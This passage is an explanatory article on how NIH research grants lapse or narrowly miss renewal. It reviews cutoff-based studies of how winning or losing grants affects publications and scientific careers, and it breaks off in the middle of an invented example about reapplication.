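# Grant lapses and narrowly missed renewals: their effects on later research

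## How research grants run out

A research grant is money that a government agency or foundation gives a university for a fixed term so that a named scientist can carry out a project there. When the term ends, the scientist has to compete for another grant. A laboratory that pays its staff from grants can lose that income if the next award comes months late, the application falls just short, or the funder cancels a grant that still has years to run. Economists have studied how these losses affect papers, staff and careers, and much of their evidence concerns the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for biomedical research. NIH awarded $35.3 billion in grants in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026).

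### The R01 cycle

More than half of that money, $20.8 billion, went to the R01, NIH's standard research project grant, and its close equivalents. The scientist who holds an R01, called its principal investigator, runs the lab it pays for, but the award formally goes to the institution (NIH, 2026). An R01 usually lasts four or five years. All six principal investigators interviewed for *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) said that an R01 has few or no good substitutes.

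During a grant's term, the money is close to certain. NIH has traditionally paid its grants in yearly installments. Jeremy Berg, who directed one of NIH's institutes until 2011, writes in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* that it has historically paid the next installment 98 to 99% of the time. To continue the grant after the term ends, the investigator must submit a competing renewal, an application for another term that reviewers judge against other applications.

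*Apply for a Renewal*, a guide from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, describes the procedure. A renewal keeps the project's long-term goals and proposes new specific aims. Reviewers look at what the lab achieved with the current grant, including the number and quality of its papers. Applying early leaves time for a second attempt but gives the investigator less to show, while waiting for results risks a gap in funding. Most investigators start about a year before the grant ends. If the application fails, the investigator can revise and resubmit it once. After that, the investigator can only submit a new application, which cannot mention the earlier attempts.

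A panel of outside scientists scores each application, and for R01s NIH converts the score to a percentile. Lower percentiles are better, so an application at the 10th percentile ranks roughly in the best tenth. Many institutes then set a payline, the rank at which they stop making awards. An application that ranks slightly worse than the payline is a near miss, and one that ranks slightly better is a narrow win. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Number of RPG Awards*, a yearly account of its research project grants, the institute funded R01s up to the 10th percentile in 2024, with a second, more generous payline at the 17th.

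The cancer institute makes exceptions to its funding lines. Of the 1,224 competing grants it funded in 2024, it counted 888 as within the lines and 336 as exceptions. Applicants also cannot know where next year's line will fall. In fiscal 2025 the institute withdrew its interim R01 line and never set an official one. That year Joshua Jacobs, a biomedical engineer at Columbia University, had a proposal with a 7 percent score, which he thought "surely would be funded in previous years". He told the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, for its article *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience related grants in 2025*, that he did not know whether to close down his existing projects.

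NIH accepts new R01 applications three times a year. After the scoring panel, an advisory council reviews the applications, typically about seven months after the due date, according to a 2019 edition of NIAID's *Timelines for Assignment, Review, & Funding*. The institute then funds applications in score order, and some applicants have to wait until near the end of the fiscal year. An application that succeeds on the first try typically leads to an award 8 to 20 months after the due date, according to NIAID's *Timelines & Due Dates*. An investigator who applies a year before the old grant ends and waits the full 20 months has an eight-month gap between grants, even if the first application succeeds.

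### The odds of renewal

Tham and colleagues say in a footnote that about 20% of renewal applications succeed in a given year. That figure is probably too low, because it matches NIH's success rate for all R01 applications, including first-time ones. In NIH's historical tables, that combined rate is between 17% and 23% in every year from 2005 to 2017. First-time applications largely determine the combined rate because they far outnumber renewals. At the National Cancer Institute in 2024, there were 10,064 first-time applications and 419 renewals.

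The cancer institute reports the two kinds separately, and the difference is large:

| Cancer institute, all research project grants | Renewals funded | New applications funded |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 145 of 419 (35%) | 1,177 of 10,064 (12%) |
| Fiscal 2025 | 148 of 464 (32%) | 950 of 11,243 (8%) |

These numbers come from one institute and include small-business and other project grants as well as R01s, so they are at best a rough guide to the R01. Renewals there were funded at about three times the rate of new applications in 2024 and nearly four times the rate in 2025, but two out of three renewals still failed. The yearly rate also understates a lab's eventual chances, because a lab that fails one year can resubmit and succeed the next.

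In NIH's latest published summary, which combines new and renewal applications, the success rate for R01-equivalent grants was 21.6% in fiscal 2023, 18.7% in 2024 and 13.0% in 2025. Applications rose by 12% that last year and awards fell by 22%, to 5,471. Part of the cause is that, since the summer of 2025, NIH has committed half of its remaining money for competing project grants to awards that it funds in full at the start. A four-year grant funded this way uses about as much of one year's budget as four grants paid in yearly installments. Berg counts 743 R01s with multiyear funding in fiscal 2025, compared with 21 the year before. The cancer institute warns that the change makes its 2025 figures hard to compare with those from earlier years. Grant numbers showed no sign of recovery by the spring of 2026. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) counts 13,636 NIH grants between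 October and April of fiscal 2026, down from 17,878 in the same months of fiscal 2024.

The correction doesn't undermine Tham and colleagues' main results, because they studied only renewals that eventually succeeded. It does matter for judging how much risk an established lab faces. Such a lab seems to have had better odds of renewal than the headline rate implies, but it also has more to lose than a first-time applicant.

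### Who lives on the money

A lab whose grant runs out stands to lose mostly people. A year before its grant ended, the median lab with a single R01 spent $13,900 a month on staff and $900 on outside suppliers. Laboratory animals were the only other large expense that the interviewed investigators mentioned. Tham and colleagues identified about 4,200 people in 600 single-R01 labs. About 21% were faculty, 31% were postdocs or graduate students, and 48% were technicians, staff scientists, undergraduates and others.

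Academics call a salary that depends on grants "soft money", and people in a lab rely on it to different degrees. Faculty often have long-term contracts with the university. Graduate students have some protection too, because departments commit to funding their training and can move them into teaching. Postdocs and technicians usually have neither kind of protection. Tham and colleagues quote a lab technician who took a job with six months of guaranteed funding and stayed for four years on a salary pieced together from half a dozen grants.

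Staff may leave before the money runs out. One investigator described a union contract that required the university to warn employees six months ahead if their funding was not yet secure. A technician who gets that letter starts looking for another job and may have left by the time the renewal comes through, so a lab can lose staff even if its funding never lapses. Investigators try to guard against this by holding a second R01, which lets them shift salaries from one grant to the other. Universities sometimes offer bridge funding, short-term money to keep a group together until the next decision, but the investigators thought the sums were too small to save jobs.

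### Four ways the money stops

Discussions of "losing funding" often run together four events that do different things to a lab.

In a **delayed renewal**, the old grant ends before its successor begins, though the lab does eventually get the award. The gap between the two grants is a lapse. The lab is still working, and reviewers have approved its next project or soon will. Lapses are common, and about a fifth of the renewed R01s in Tham and colleagues' data had one of more than 30 days. While they wait, nobody in the lab can be sure the money will return. A good review score gives the investigator some confidence but no start date. Congress rarely passes the federal budget by the start of the fiscal year, and until it does, NIH tends to fund only high-priority grants and delay the rest.

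On the day the old grant ends, a lab with a **narrowly refused renewal** is in much the same position as one whose renewal is delayed. The score gives a few months' warning that the renewal may fail, and the money returns only if the resubmission succeeds or the investigator finds another grant. Often the two cases can be distinguished only later, because a lab that fails, resubmits and wins appears in the records as a delayed renewal. Tham and colleagues estimate that each extra resubmission raises the probability of a lapse by 12 percentage points. Some investigators have no other funding. NIH classes as "at-risk" those who have held a substantial NIH grant before and will have no NIH funding the following year unless they win something this year. In fiscal 2025, 8,740 of them applied for new R01-type grants and 16.9% succeeded, down from 27.0% in 2023. These figures exclude renewal applications.

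A researcher with a **refused first grant** has no NIH-funded payroll to lose. NIH's early-stage investigators, who are within ten years of their last degree or clinical training and have not yet won a substantial NIH grant, are typically about 40 years old. In fiscal 2025, 6,065 of them applied for new R01-type grants and 1,144 succeeded, or 18.9%, down from 29.8% two years earlier. They know beforehand that refusal is likely. Because they have no earlier grant to restore, a refusal leads to a late start or a change of career, whereas a failed renewal leads first to layoffs. Applying findings about first-time applicants to established labs therefore requires justification.

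In a **termination**, the funder cancels a grant before its term ends. This can happen to any grant holder, however good the original score, and investigators can't predict it from the renewal calendar. They hire staff expecting the remaining installments to arrive, which for decades was a safe assumption. Funding resumes only if the funder reverses its decision or someone forces it to.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

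Comparing scientists who won grants with scientists who did not is a poor way to measure the effect of losing a grant, because funders pick the stronger applicants. NIAID tells investigators that reviewers are likely to give an edge to people with a proven record. Winners would therefore have published more than losers even if the grants had no effect. The problem is worse for renewals, because a lab's output during one term helps determine whether it gets the next.

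It is less clear how much stronger the winners are near the funding line. At NIGMS, the NIH institute for general medical sciences, new investigators whose original applications had scored at the 20th percentile or worse later renewed their grants about as often as those who had scored in the top tenth, or more often. This fits the idea that scores are weak predictors of who will do well. However, the institute had singled out some of those weaker-scoring applications for funding, so they may have been the best of their group.

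Researchers use two methods to try to get around the selection problem. Regression discontinuity compares applicants who narrowly missed funding with those who narrowly won it, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one, so that constant differences between the groups cancel out.

Tham and colleagues used difference-in-differences. Before their grants ended, the single-R01 labs that later had a lapse published about 12.4 papers a year, compared with 9.1 in the labs that had none. Simply comparing output after the lapse would have mixed this earlier difference with the effect of the delay. Difference-in-differences can account for it if the two groups were on parallel paths beforehand, and Tham and colleagues found that jobs and earnings in the two groups were. The higher earlier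 output of the labs that lapsed is also evidence against the idea that delays mainly affect weak labs.

Neither method corrects for people who drop out of the data. A study that includes only scientists who applied again may have selection bias, because the rejected applicants who remain may be the most determined or the most able. Their results can overstate how well rejected applicants did in general.

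### What the studies measure

Employment and earnings are the only common measures that cover everyone in the lab, including technicians. Tham and colleagues matched payroll data from 33 research universities to US tax and unemployment-insurance records. Those records don't cover jobs abroad, so a postdoc who has moved to Germany looks the same as one with no job. The team used the 2020 census to estimate how many people had left the country. The records also identify the employer but not the type of work, so they cannot show whether someone who moved to a company still does research.

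Later NIH grants are easy to count because NIH publishes its awards, but the count misses substitution, the replacement of a lost grant with money from another source. It doesn't distinguish an investigator who moves to foundation money from one who closes the lab.

Papers are the most familiar measure, and they can be used to follow researchers who move abroad. They reflect the principal investigator's work much better than that of the staff, many of whom never appear as authors. A paper published during a lapse usually reports work that the previous grant paid for, so a count taken too soon can miss the damage. Citations give some indication of how much other scientists use the work, but they take years to accumulate and depend heavily on the size of the field. Neither papers nor citations capture projects that the lab dropped when the money stopped.

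## Publications after narrowly winning or losing a grant

Much of the evidence on how a grant affects later papers comes from scientists who scored close to a funding line. Among NIH applicants, a grant seems to have led to about one extra paper in five years. In the former Soviet Union, after the state stopped paying for science, a far smaller grant more than doubled its recipients' publications. What a comparison at the funding line can measure helps explain why these results differ so much.

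### How a comparison at the funding line works

When a funder ranks 500 applications and has money for 100, the applications in 100th and 101st place are probably about equally good, and a single different reviewer might have reversed their order. But only one of the two scientists gets a grant. If a researcher collects many such cases and compares how many papers the winners and losers later publish, the difference should be the effect of the grant. This is the simplest form of regression discontinuity.

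There are rarely enough applicants right at the line, so researchers also include people who scored somewhat better or worse. They plot each applicant's later papers against the distance between the score and the line, and fit a smooth curve through the points. The curve accounts for applicants with better scores tending to publish more anyway. Any sudden jump in the curve at the line is the estimated effect of winning the grant.

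Comparing narrow winners with near misses only works if nothing else changes abruptly at the funding line. It would fail if, for example, well-connected applicants could find out where the line was and persuade reviewers to move them over it. Researchers can check for such problems by comparing the papers each group published before applying. The grant can't have affected those, so if the two groups' records already differed, something is wrong with the comparison.

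Real funding lines also leak. Program staff may pass over an application with a good score or fund one with a worse score. Some winners turn the money down, and some near misses resubmit and succeed. The plain difference between the two sides then understates what a grant does, because some narrow winners never hold one and some near misses do. The fix is to divide the difference in papers by the difference in the share of scientists who got grants:

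$$\text{effect of one grant} = \frac{\text{papers by narrow winners} - \text{papers by near misses}}{\text{funded share of narrow winners} - \text{funded share of near misses}}$$

In an invented example, narrow winners publish 14.7 papers each in five years and near misses publish 14.0. Grants go to 80% of the narrow winners and 10% of the near misses. With 100 scientists in each group, the narrow winners hold 70 more grants and publish 70 more papers in total, which is one extra paper per extra grant (0.7 / 0.7 = 1).

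Economists call this version a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity. Its estimate applies only to scientists whose funding depended on which side of the cutoff they fell on, so those who would have gotten the grant either way don't affect it.

The method needs many applicants because scientists differ so much in how many papers they publish. Suppose the example has 1,000 people on each side and the standard deviation of their paper counts is 15, about the same as among real NIH applicants. The 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about −0.9 to 2.9 papers, so even with 2,000 people, a researcher couldn't tell an effect of one paper from no effect. Leakier lines widen the interval. If the gap in funding between the two sides were 16 percentage points instead of 70, it would be more than four times as wide.

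### NIH applicants from 1980 to 2000

Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used this method on R01 and F32 applications sent to NIH between 1980 and 2000. The F32 is a fellowship of up to three years for people who have just finished their graduate training. They matched applicants to papers by name and kept only applicants with uncommon surnames, a little under half of the total, to avoid mixing people up. They also left out R01 applications that reviewers had thought too weak to score. The final sample had 54,742 R01 applications from 18,135 researchers and 13,462 fellowship applications from 12,189 researchers.

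NIH had no single funding line in those years, so Jacob and Lefgren worked out where each line would have been if staff had funded applications strictly in order of score, and measured every application's distance from it. They counted an R01 application as successful if NIH eventually funded it, even after a resubmission. About half of the applications in the sample won funding on that attempt, and 72% eventually did. Because so many near misses were funded later, scoring on the right side of the line raised a scientist's chance of eventually getting the R01 by only 16 percentage points. For the fellowships, where few people resubmit, the increase was 34 points.

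Scientists who received an R01 grant published 2.6 more papers over the next five years than unsuccessful applicants, who published about 14. The gap shrank to 1.2 papers after Jacob and Lefgren adjusted for the review score, the applicant's background, and earlier papers and funding, so more than half of it came from differences between the applicants. When they compared applicants near the funding cutoff, the estimated gap was 0.85 papers, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.07 to 2.77.

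Jacob and Lefgren estimate that a grant, worth roughly $1.7 million on average, led to about one additional paper, an increase of 7%. The journal version, Jacob and Lefgren (2011), has the same title, covers only the R01s and gives the same figure. The confidence interval at the funding line includes both zero and a 19% increase, but rules out anything like a doubling. Citations rose by about 8%, which was also too little to distinguish from zero. Winners may have led more of the work themselves, since their first-author papers rose by 22%, but that result is borderline.

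The R01s failed the check on earlier papers. Near the funding line, winners had published about 5.5 fewer papers than near misses in the ten years before they applied, against an average of roughly 25, so the curve through the scores didn't fully capture how the two groups differed. Jacob and Lefgren conclude that the estimate at the funding line is probably too low, and they treat 0.85 and 1.18 as rough lower and upper bounds. That is reasonable, but the estimate is less stable than those bounds imply. It fell to −2.3 papers when they left out the controls for applicants' backgrounds and earlier records, and to −0.3 when they fitted a straight line through the scores. None of their versions produced an increase of more than 1.5 papers.

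The fellowships did better on the same check. They led to 0.86 more papers in five years, an increase of about 20% over the 4.6 among unsuccessful applicants. Five years later the fellows still seemed to be ahead. The two kinds of award had almost the same absolute effect, but a fellowship costs a small fraction of what an R01 does. Jacob and Lefgren note that a fellowship is probably the main or only source of funding at that career stage, and that it keeps some people in research who would otherwise have left.

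Jacob and Lefgren treat a lab that missed the funding line, resubmitted and got its R01 a year late as funded, so any papers it lost during the gap don't count as an effect of missing out. Tham and colleagues studied such labs and found harm in those with a single R01. Jacob and Lefgren found a small effect for scientists who never won the grant they had applied for. Some of these scientists may not have resubmitted because they already had other money, so Jacob and Lefgren think their figure is probably lower than the effect for everyone near the line.

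### Where near misses found money

Such a small effect could mean that extra money does little for scientists near the funding cutoff, perhaps because they already have enough. It could also mean that scientists who narrowly miss a grant get money elsewhere (substitution). The size of the effect doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and Jacob and Lefgren don't claim that it does.

To show how far substitution could go, they describe a market with many funders who all want to back the most productive research and who all know how good each scientist is. If NIH turns down a strong project, another funder will pick it up. Losing one particular grant would then not hurt a scientist's research, even if research money in general were very productive. Other funders are less likely to step in if NIH cares about a subject they ignore, or knows something about the applicant that they don't.

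Jacob and Lefgren checked whether near misses got money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), another federal research funder, instead. R01 winners did get less NSF money than near misses, but only about $22,000 less, which is small compared with $1.7 million. They also read the acknowledgements in published papers, which list funders. They randomly chose 500 researchers from the three largest NIH institutes and looked for two papers by each, published three to five years after the application. The average paper listed between two and three sources of funding. Winners' papers were 18 percentage points more likely to mention NIH, but unsuccessful applicants' papers were just as likely to mention at least one funder and listed about the same number of funders.

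This is decent evidence that unsuccessful applicants kept working with funding, often a coauthor's, but weaker evidence that they replaced the grant they had lost. If they had found new funders, their papers should have acknowledged money from outside NIH more often than winners' papers did. The difference was 4 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Acknowledgements also don't give amounts, so a small foundation award counts the same as an R01, and abandoned projects produce no papers to check. Jacob and Lefgren suspect that a refusal makes it hard to pursue more marginal projects that haven't attracted coauthors with funding.

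Substitution also limits what we can conclude from the result about science as a whole. Applicants who narrowly miss a grant can rely on other funders and colleagues only while those sources still have money. Jacob and Lefgren point out that NIH could be increasing the total amount of research even if each grant does little for the person who narrowly wins it. Their method can't detect this because it compares applicants with one another.

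### Soviet scientists after 1991

If substitution explains the small effect of an R01, grants should matter much more where researchers have no other funders. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, studied a situation close to this. When the Soviet Union collapsed, public funding for science nearly ended. Some researchers earned $7 a month, and others went unpaid for long stretches. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would give $100 million over two years to support scientists there.

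The program began with emergency grants of $500 in cash, roughly a year's salary. According to Ganguli's 2011 working paper of the same title, Soros wanted to pay people within months, so his foundation skipped peer review and gave a grant to every applicant who met its conditions. Basic scientists qualified if they had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, had spent at most three months of that year working abroad, and promised to spend most of 1993 on their research. More than 28,000 scientists received grants.

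Ganguli compared scientists whose third paper came out just before or just after the starting date for eligibility, rather than scientists with two papers and those with three, because one paper is a big difference at that level. For example, two physicists might each have published three papers, two of them in 1992. If one's third paper came out in 1988 and the other's in 1987, only the first qualified, though the two were otherwise much alike. Some eligible people never applied, so Ganguli used the fuzzy version of the method.

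For scientists at the margin, the grant more than doubled publications. It also made them more likely to stay in science, and Ganguli describes the effects as long-lasting. Staying in science means continuing to publish, so someone who kept a laboratory job but published nothing would count as having left. The dates are also only in whole years, so Ganguli couldn't compare people who missed the deadline by a week with people who made it by a week.

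The gap between 7% and more than 100% comes partly from different starting points. Jacob and Lefgren's unsuccessful applicants published about 14 papers in five years. Ganguli's scientists at the margin had published about three in a similar period, and Soviet output then fell sharply. One extra paper is a 100% increase for a scientist who would otherwise publish one, but only about 7% for a scientist who would otherwise publish 14. The two grants may therefore have had similar effects in number of papers, even though Ganguli's grant was $500 and Jacob and Lefgren's was $1.7 million.

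Many of the grantees Ganguli studied remembered spending their Soros money on living expenses, and the foundation didn't monitor how they used it. An R01, by contrast, pays for a project and staff, usually in a lab that would exist in some form without it. The Soros grant seems to have worked mainly by letting people afford to remain scientists.

### Whether other money explains the difference

The United States in the 1990s and Russia in 1993 differed in more than the number of funders, so a comparison within a single study is better. Ganguli found that the grants kept people in science mainly outside Moscow. Scientists in Moscow had higher wages, other jobs to go to and more alternative funding. This is what one would expect if other funding matters, but Moscow's better-paid jobs make it hard to say how much of the difference was due to research funding.

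Jacob and Lefgren's fellowship results are consistent with this. Funding raised publications by 20% for new postdocs, who have few alternatives, and by 7% for established scientists, who have many. But postdocs also publish less to begin with, so the same extra paper is a larger percentage increase for them, as it was for the Soviet scientists.

The Research Council of Norway, a public body, is the country's main funder in every scientific field, so rejected applicants have relatively few other places to go. In *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines*, Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani (2023) studied 13,474 applications that 6,665 researchers made to the council between 2011 and 2018. They didn't have full records of which panel had judged each application, so they inferred the funding line for each program and year from the grades of the winning applications.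 Scoring above the line raised the chance of funding by about 22 percentage points.

Adda and colleagues' preferred estimate is that a grant added 5.1 articles two to four years after the application. Unfunded applicants published 9.1, so this is an increase of 57%, far above anything in the NIH data. However, when Adda and colleagues compared only applicants from the same year, the effect fell to 1.2 articles and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. Jacob and Lefgren controlled for the year, so the smaller Norwegian estimate is the fairer one to compare with theirs. It is about 14%, but so imprecise that it is compatible with both a modest loss and an increase of more than half.

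| Grant | Other money | Effect on papers |
|---|---|---|
| R01, United States (Jacob and Lefgren) | Many other funders | About 1 on a base of 14 (7%), not clearly above zero |
| Postdoctoral fellowship, United States (Jacob and Lefgren) | Little | 0.86 on a base of 4.6 (about 20%) |
| Research council grant, Norway (Adda and colleagues) | One main funder | 5.1 on a base of 9.1 (57%), or 1.2 (14%) among applicants from the same year |
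| $500 emergency grant, former Soviet Union (Ganguli) | Almost none | More than doubled |

Effects get larger down the table, as other money gets scarcer, but this is only suggestive because there are just four rows, the Norwegian number is unstable and the grants are of very different kinds. One Norwegian result also fits poorly with the idea that rejected applicants replace the money. Grants added about 6 articles for researchers at least ten years past their first publication and only 3.5 for newer ones. Experienced researchers with good contacts should have found it easier to replace the money, so a grant should have made less difference to them. Adda and colleagues warn that newer researchers may get different kinds of grants, such as money for training, which take longer to lead to papers. These figures also come from the version of the analysis that doesn't compare applicants within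 the same year.

Adda and colleagues also summarize cutoff studies from other countries, whose results don't closely track the amount of other funding available either. Grants from Chile's national research fund raised the number of papers but not their quality. At the Dutch Technology Foundation, calls on set themes affected publications, but a program open to all disciplines did not. In Norway, open programs did better than themed ones, at least when papers in influential journals counted for more. Japanese grants in economics led to more papers and more citations. Program design seems to matter, as well as how easily rejected applicants can find other funding.

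Russia's own later grant competitions seem to have made no difference. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared funded and rejected applicants in medicine, adjusted for their earlier papers, and found no effect on later articles or citations. This fits the idea that the Soros grants had such large effects because of the emergency. But adjusting for earlier papers is a weaker test than comparing applicants just above and below a funding line, so I wouldn't put much weight on this result.

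### Funders that don't follow the scores

All of these studies assume that funders mostly follow the scores. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, argue that this is often untrue. They tested it on applications from 1996 to 2008 for the same NIH fellowship that Jacob and Lefgren had studied. Each institute makes its awards in several rounds a year. If an institute gave out ten fellowships in a round, Ginther and Heggeness checked whether they had gone to the ten applicants with the best scores.

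Staff had never gone out of order in 37.5% of the rounds, but these were mostly small and included only 10.7% of the applicants. Ginther and Heggeness then accepted any round in which staff had gone out of order for fewer than 10% of the applicants. The accepted rounds still included only 47.9% of applicants.

They also doubt that the funding line is fixed. An institute can move money between rounds or programs when it gets an unusually strong or weak batch of applications, so the quality of the applicants helps decide where the line falls. The method assumes this doesn't happen. Ginther and Heggeness instead matched funded applicants with unfunded ones who had similar scores and backgrounds. The weakness of that approach is that it assumes staff know nothing important about the applicants beyond what is in the data.

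The fuzzy comparison avoids part of this problem because it groups applicants by the side of the line on which they scored, whether or not they got the money. If staff fund a lower-scoring applicant they happen to like, narrow winners and near misses as groups are still just as similar as before, as Jacob and Lefgren point out. This discretion narrows the gap in funding between the two sides, which makes the estimate noisier but doesn't push it in one direction. A moving line is a more serious problem. If an institute stretches its budget to include one applicant it particularly wants, the last winner is no longer just above the line by luck, and dividing by the gap in funding doesn't fix that.

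The objection is much weaker for R01s. Ginther and Heggeness accept that staff use little discretion over grants this large. Jacob and Lefgren also excluded 5,089 R01 applications from institutes and years in which more than 10% of the decisions had gone against the order of the scores. The fellowship result looks more vulnerable to the objection, and it is one of the few pieces of evidence from a single study that grants matter more to people with less funding from elsewhere.

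The R01 may be developing the same problem as the fellowship, though, at least at the National Cancer Institute, which makes many exceptions and has no official funding line for 2025. Anyone repeating Jacob and Lefgren's study on that year's awards would have to infer the line, as they did, and would probably find a less sharp one.

### Renewals

Established labs mainly need to know what happens when a competing renewal narrowly fails. Jacob and Lefgren can't answer this because they pool new R01 applications with renewals and give no separate estimate for either. Their sample leans towards established scientists. The average applicant was 46, and 78% had received NIH money in the previous five years. But a scientist applying for an extra R01 while holding another is in a very different position from one whose only R01 is about to end.

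There doesn't seem to be a study comparing narrow wins and losses among competing renewals alone. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, analyzed more than 100,000 R01s, but they studied what makes a renewal more likely, not how a refusal affects the lab.

The effect of losing a renewal could be larger or smaller than one paper in five years. A lab that loses a renewal has staff to pay and experiments half done, so its output might suffer more than a rejected new applicant's. But it also has a track record to show other funders, colleagues who may be able to share their grants, and finished work still to publish.

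NIH's records distinguish renewals from new applications, so someone could estimate the effect for renewals separately, but the estimate would be imprecise. If a fifth of Jacob and Lefgren's R01 applications were renewals, and renewals alone gave the same estimate of 0.85 papers, the confidence interval would run from about −3.4 to 5.1.

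## Careers after an early near miss

Two studies compared early-career applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, and their results seem to conflict. In the Netherlands, narrow winners received more than twice as much later funding as near misses. In the United States, near misses were more likely to drop out of the NIH system, but those who stayed wrote papers that were cited more than the narrow winners' papers. Later work with six other funders suggests that the American result may reflect which near misses apply again, rather than anything they learned from failing.

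### Early grants in the Netherlands

The tendency of successful scientists to succeed again is known as cumulative advantage, or the "Matthew effect", a name the sociologist Robert Merton took from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in 1968. A first grant could produce this effect by paying for work that strengthens the next application, by impressing the next panel, or by encouraging the winner to keep applying. But stronger applicants might also have kept winning without the first grant.

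Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used the main Dutch funding scheme for young scientists to separate these explanations. The scheme's first grant, the Veni, gives €250,000 to people who have recently finished a PhD. Unlike NIH, the Dutch research council funds applications strictly in order of score. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

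Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a Vidi, the scheme's midcareer grant of up to €800,000, compared with 10% of the near misses. Elsewhere in the ranking, applicants at neighboring ranks had about the same chance of winning a Vidi, so the jump at the funding line is hard to explain by differences in ability.

The funding gap widened over time. Four years after the first competition, narrow winners had received an average of €40,000 more than near misses from four large Dutch and European grant programs. After eight years the difference was about €180,000, not counting the Veni itself. Narrow winners were also more likely to be full professors 10 to 16 years later (28% against 19%).

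Near misses fell behind partly because they were less likely to enter the next competition. Only 40% of them applied for a Vidi, compared with 59% of narrow winners. Bol and colleagues found that leaving academia or moving abroad did not explain the difference, as the non-applicants were still working in Dutch universities. The researchers attribute the lower application rate to discouragement and a lack of resources.

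Near misses who applied also won less often, with a success rate (wins divided by applications) of about 25%, compared with 44% for narrow winners. If near misses had applied as often as narrow winners but kept their success rate, about 15% of them would have won a Vidi, closing 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups. If narrow winners had applied as rarely as near misses but kept their success rate, about 18% would have won, closing 8 points. Applying less often therefore accounts for roughly a third to a half of the gap, assuming that people who didn't apply would have done about as well as those who did.

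Better research does not seem to explain the rest of the gap. Publications and citations showed no jump at the funding line, either before or after the Veni competition. Reviewers may have treated the earlier grant as a sign of quality, since past awards count in Dutch grant evaluations. Winners may also have used their funded time to write better proposals. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

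### NIH applicants who stayed

The American study, *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019), covers R01 applications from 1990 to 2005 by scientists who had first applied to NIH within the previous three years. Like Jacob and Lefgren, Wang and colleagues had to infer the funding line, and they set it at the third-worst funded score for each review panel and year. This gave them 623 near misses and 561 narrow winners, whose earlier records were alike on every measure they checked. They followed both groups for ten years.

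A near miss made people more likely to disappear from the NIH system. The near-miss group had 11.2% fewer active investigators than the winners in the year after the decision, and 11.8% fewer in the seventh year. Using the fuzzy version of the cutoff comparison, Wang and colleagues estimate that one near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing within ten years.

"Active" here means that the person later applied for or received an NIH grant. The figure therefore measures attrition from NIH's applicant pool, and the number who left science must be smaller.

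The near misses who stayed did surprisingly well. They published about as many papers as the narrow winners, but 16.1% of their papers in the first five years were "hits", meaning in the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. Their papers also averaged more citations within five years of publication, 32.3 against 27.0. Their lead was similar for papers from the second five years.

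The near misses did this with less money. They received about $290,000 less per person from NIH over the first five years, though the two groups were level over the next five. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that near misses replaced the lost money with grants from other funders. Narrow winners got more from the National Science Foundation in the first five years, and near misses got no more than winners from other agencies. In Jacob and Lefgren's sample of mostly established scientists, near misses got slightly more from the foundation, perhaps because senior scientists find it easier to turn to a second funder.

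The citation result is suggestive but not conclusive. The comparison of hit rates has a p-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large. But it treats every paper as a separate observation, when the papers come from only about a thousand people and papers by the same person tend to be cited at similar rates. When Wang and colleagues counted hit papers per person instead, near misses had 19% more, or about two extra papers over ten years (p = 0.107). The fuzzy comparison, which allows for several papers by one person, put the increase in the hit rate at 6.1 percentage points (p = 0.041).

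### How Wang and colleagues tested for selection

An alternative explanation is that the near-miss applicants who stayed were the most able or determined from the start. Wang and colleagues call this the screening hypothesis and tested it in several ways.

Among both near misses and winners, those who left had weaker earlier records than those who stayed, and the near misses who stayed had no better earlier records than the winners who stayed. This counts against the idea that near misses were filtered more harshly, but only for qualities visible before the decision. A scientist whose papers do well in the years after a refusal has more reason to apply again than one whose papers go unnoticed. That kind of selection acts on the outcome the study measures, and earlier records cannot reveal it.

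Wang and colleagues call their second test conservative removal. Suppose 90 of 100 narrow winners stay active but only 80 of 100 near misses do. If screening explains the near misses' lead, it must be because ten more weak people left their group. The test therefore removes ten of the remaining winners, leaving 80 in each group. They removed the winners who turned out to have published the fewest hits and the most papers, which raises the winners' hit rate by about as much as removing that many people can. The near misses still had a higher hit rate and more citations per paper, so Wang and colleagues concluded that screening could explain only part of the gap.

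They also dropped the requirement that people apply again and compared everyone who had published at least one paper in the period. Near misses still had the higher hit rate. This is probably their best answer to the objection that the result depends on who reapplies, although it still leaves out people who stopped publishing.

Finally, Wang and colleagues tested whether failure had led near misses to do more novel work, find more eminent collaborators, change subject or move to another university. Near misses changed institution about as often as narrow winners (40% against 42%) and were slightly more likely to publish on fashionable topics, but none of these factors explained their lead, separately or together. Wang and colleagues suggest that effort or grit may be responsible. Both are hard to observe, and weaker researchers leaving the group would also produce a lead that these factors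 don't explain, even if those who stayed had not changed.

The paper describes its findings as "consistent with" Nietzsche's line that what doesn't kill me makes me stronger. Northwestern University's press release made a much stronger claim in its title, *Science proves that what doesn't kill you makes you stronger* (2019).

### How reapplication can create a lead

An invented example shows how such a lead can appear when failure has no effect. A group of 100 narrow winners and a group of 100 near misses each contain 50 strong scientists, whose papers have an average impact of 6, and 50 weak ones, whose papers average 2. Both groups average 4, and the funding decision changes nobody's work.

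Some people in each group later apply for another grant:

| Group | Strong scientists who reapply | Weak scientists who reapply | Average impact of those who reapply |
|---|---|---|---|
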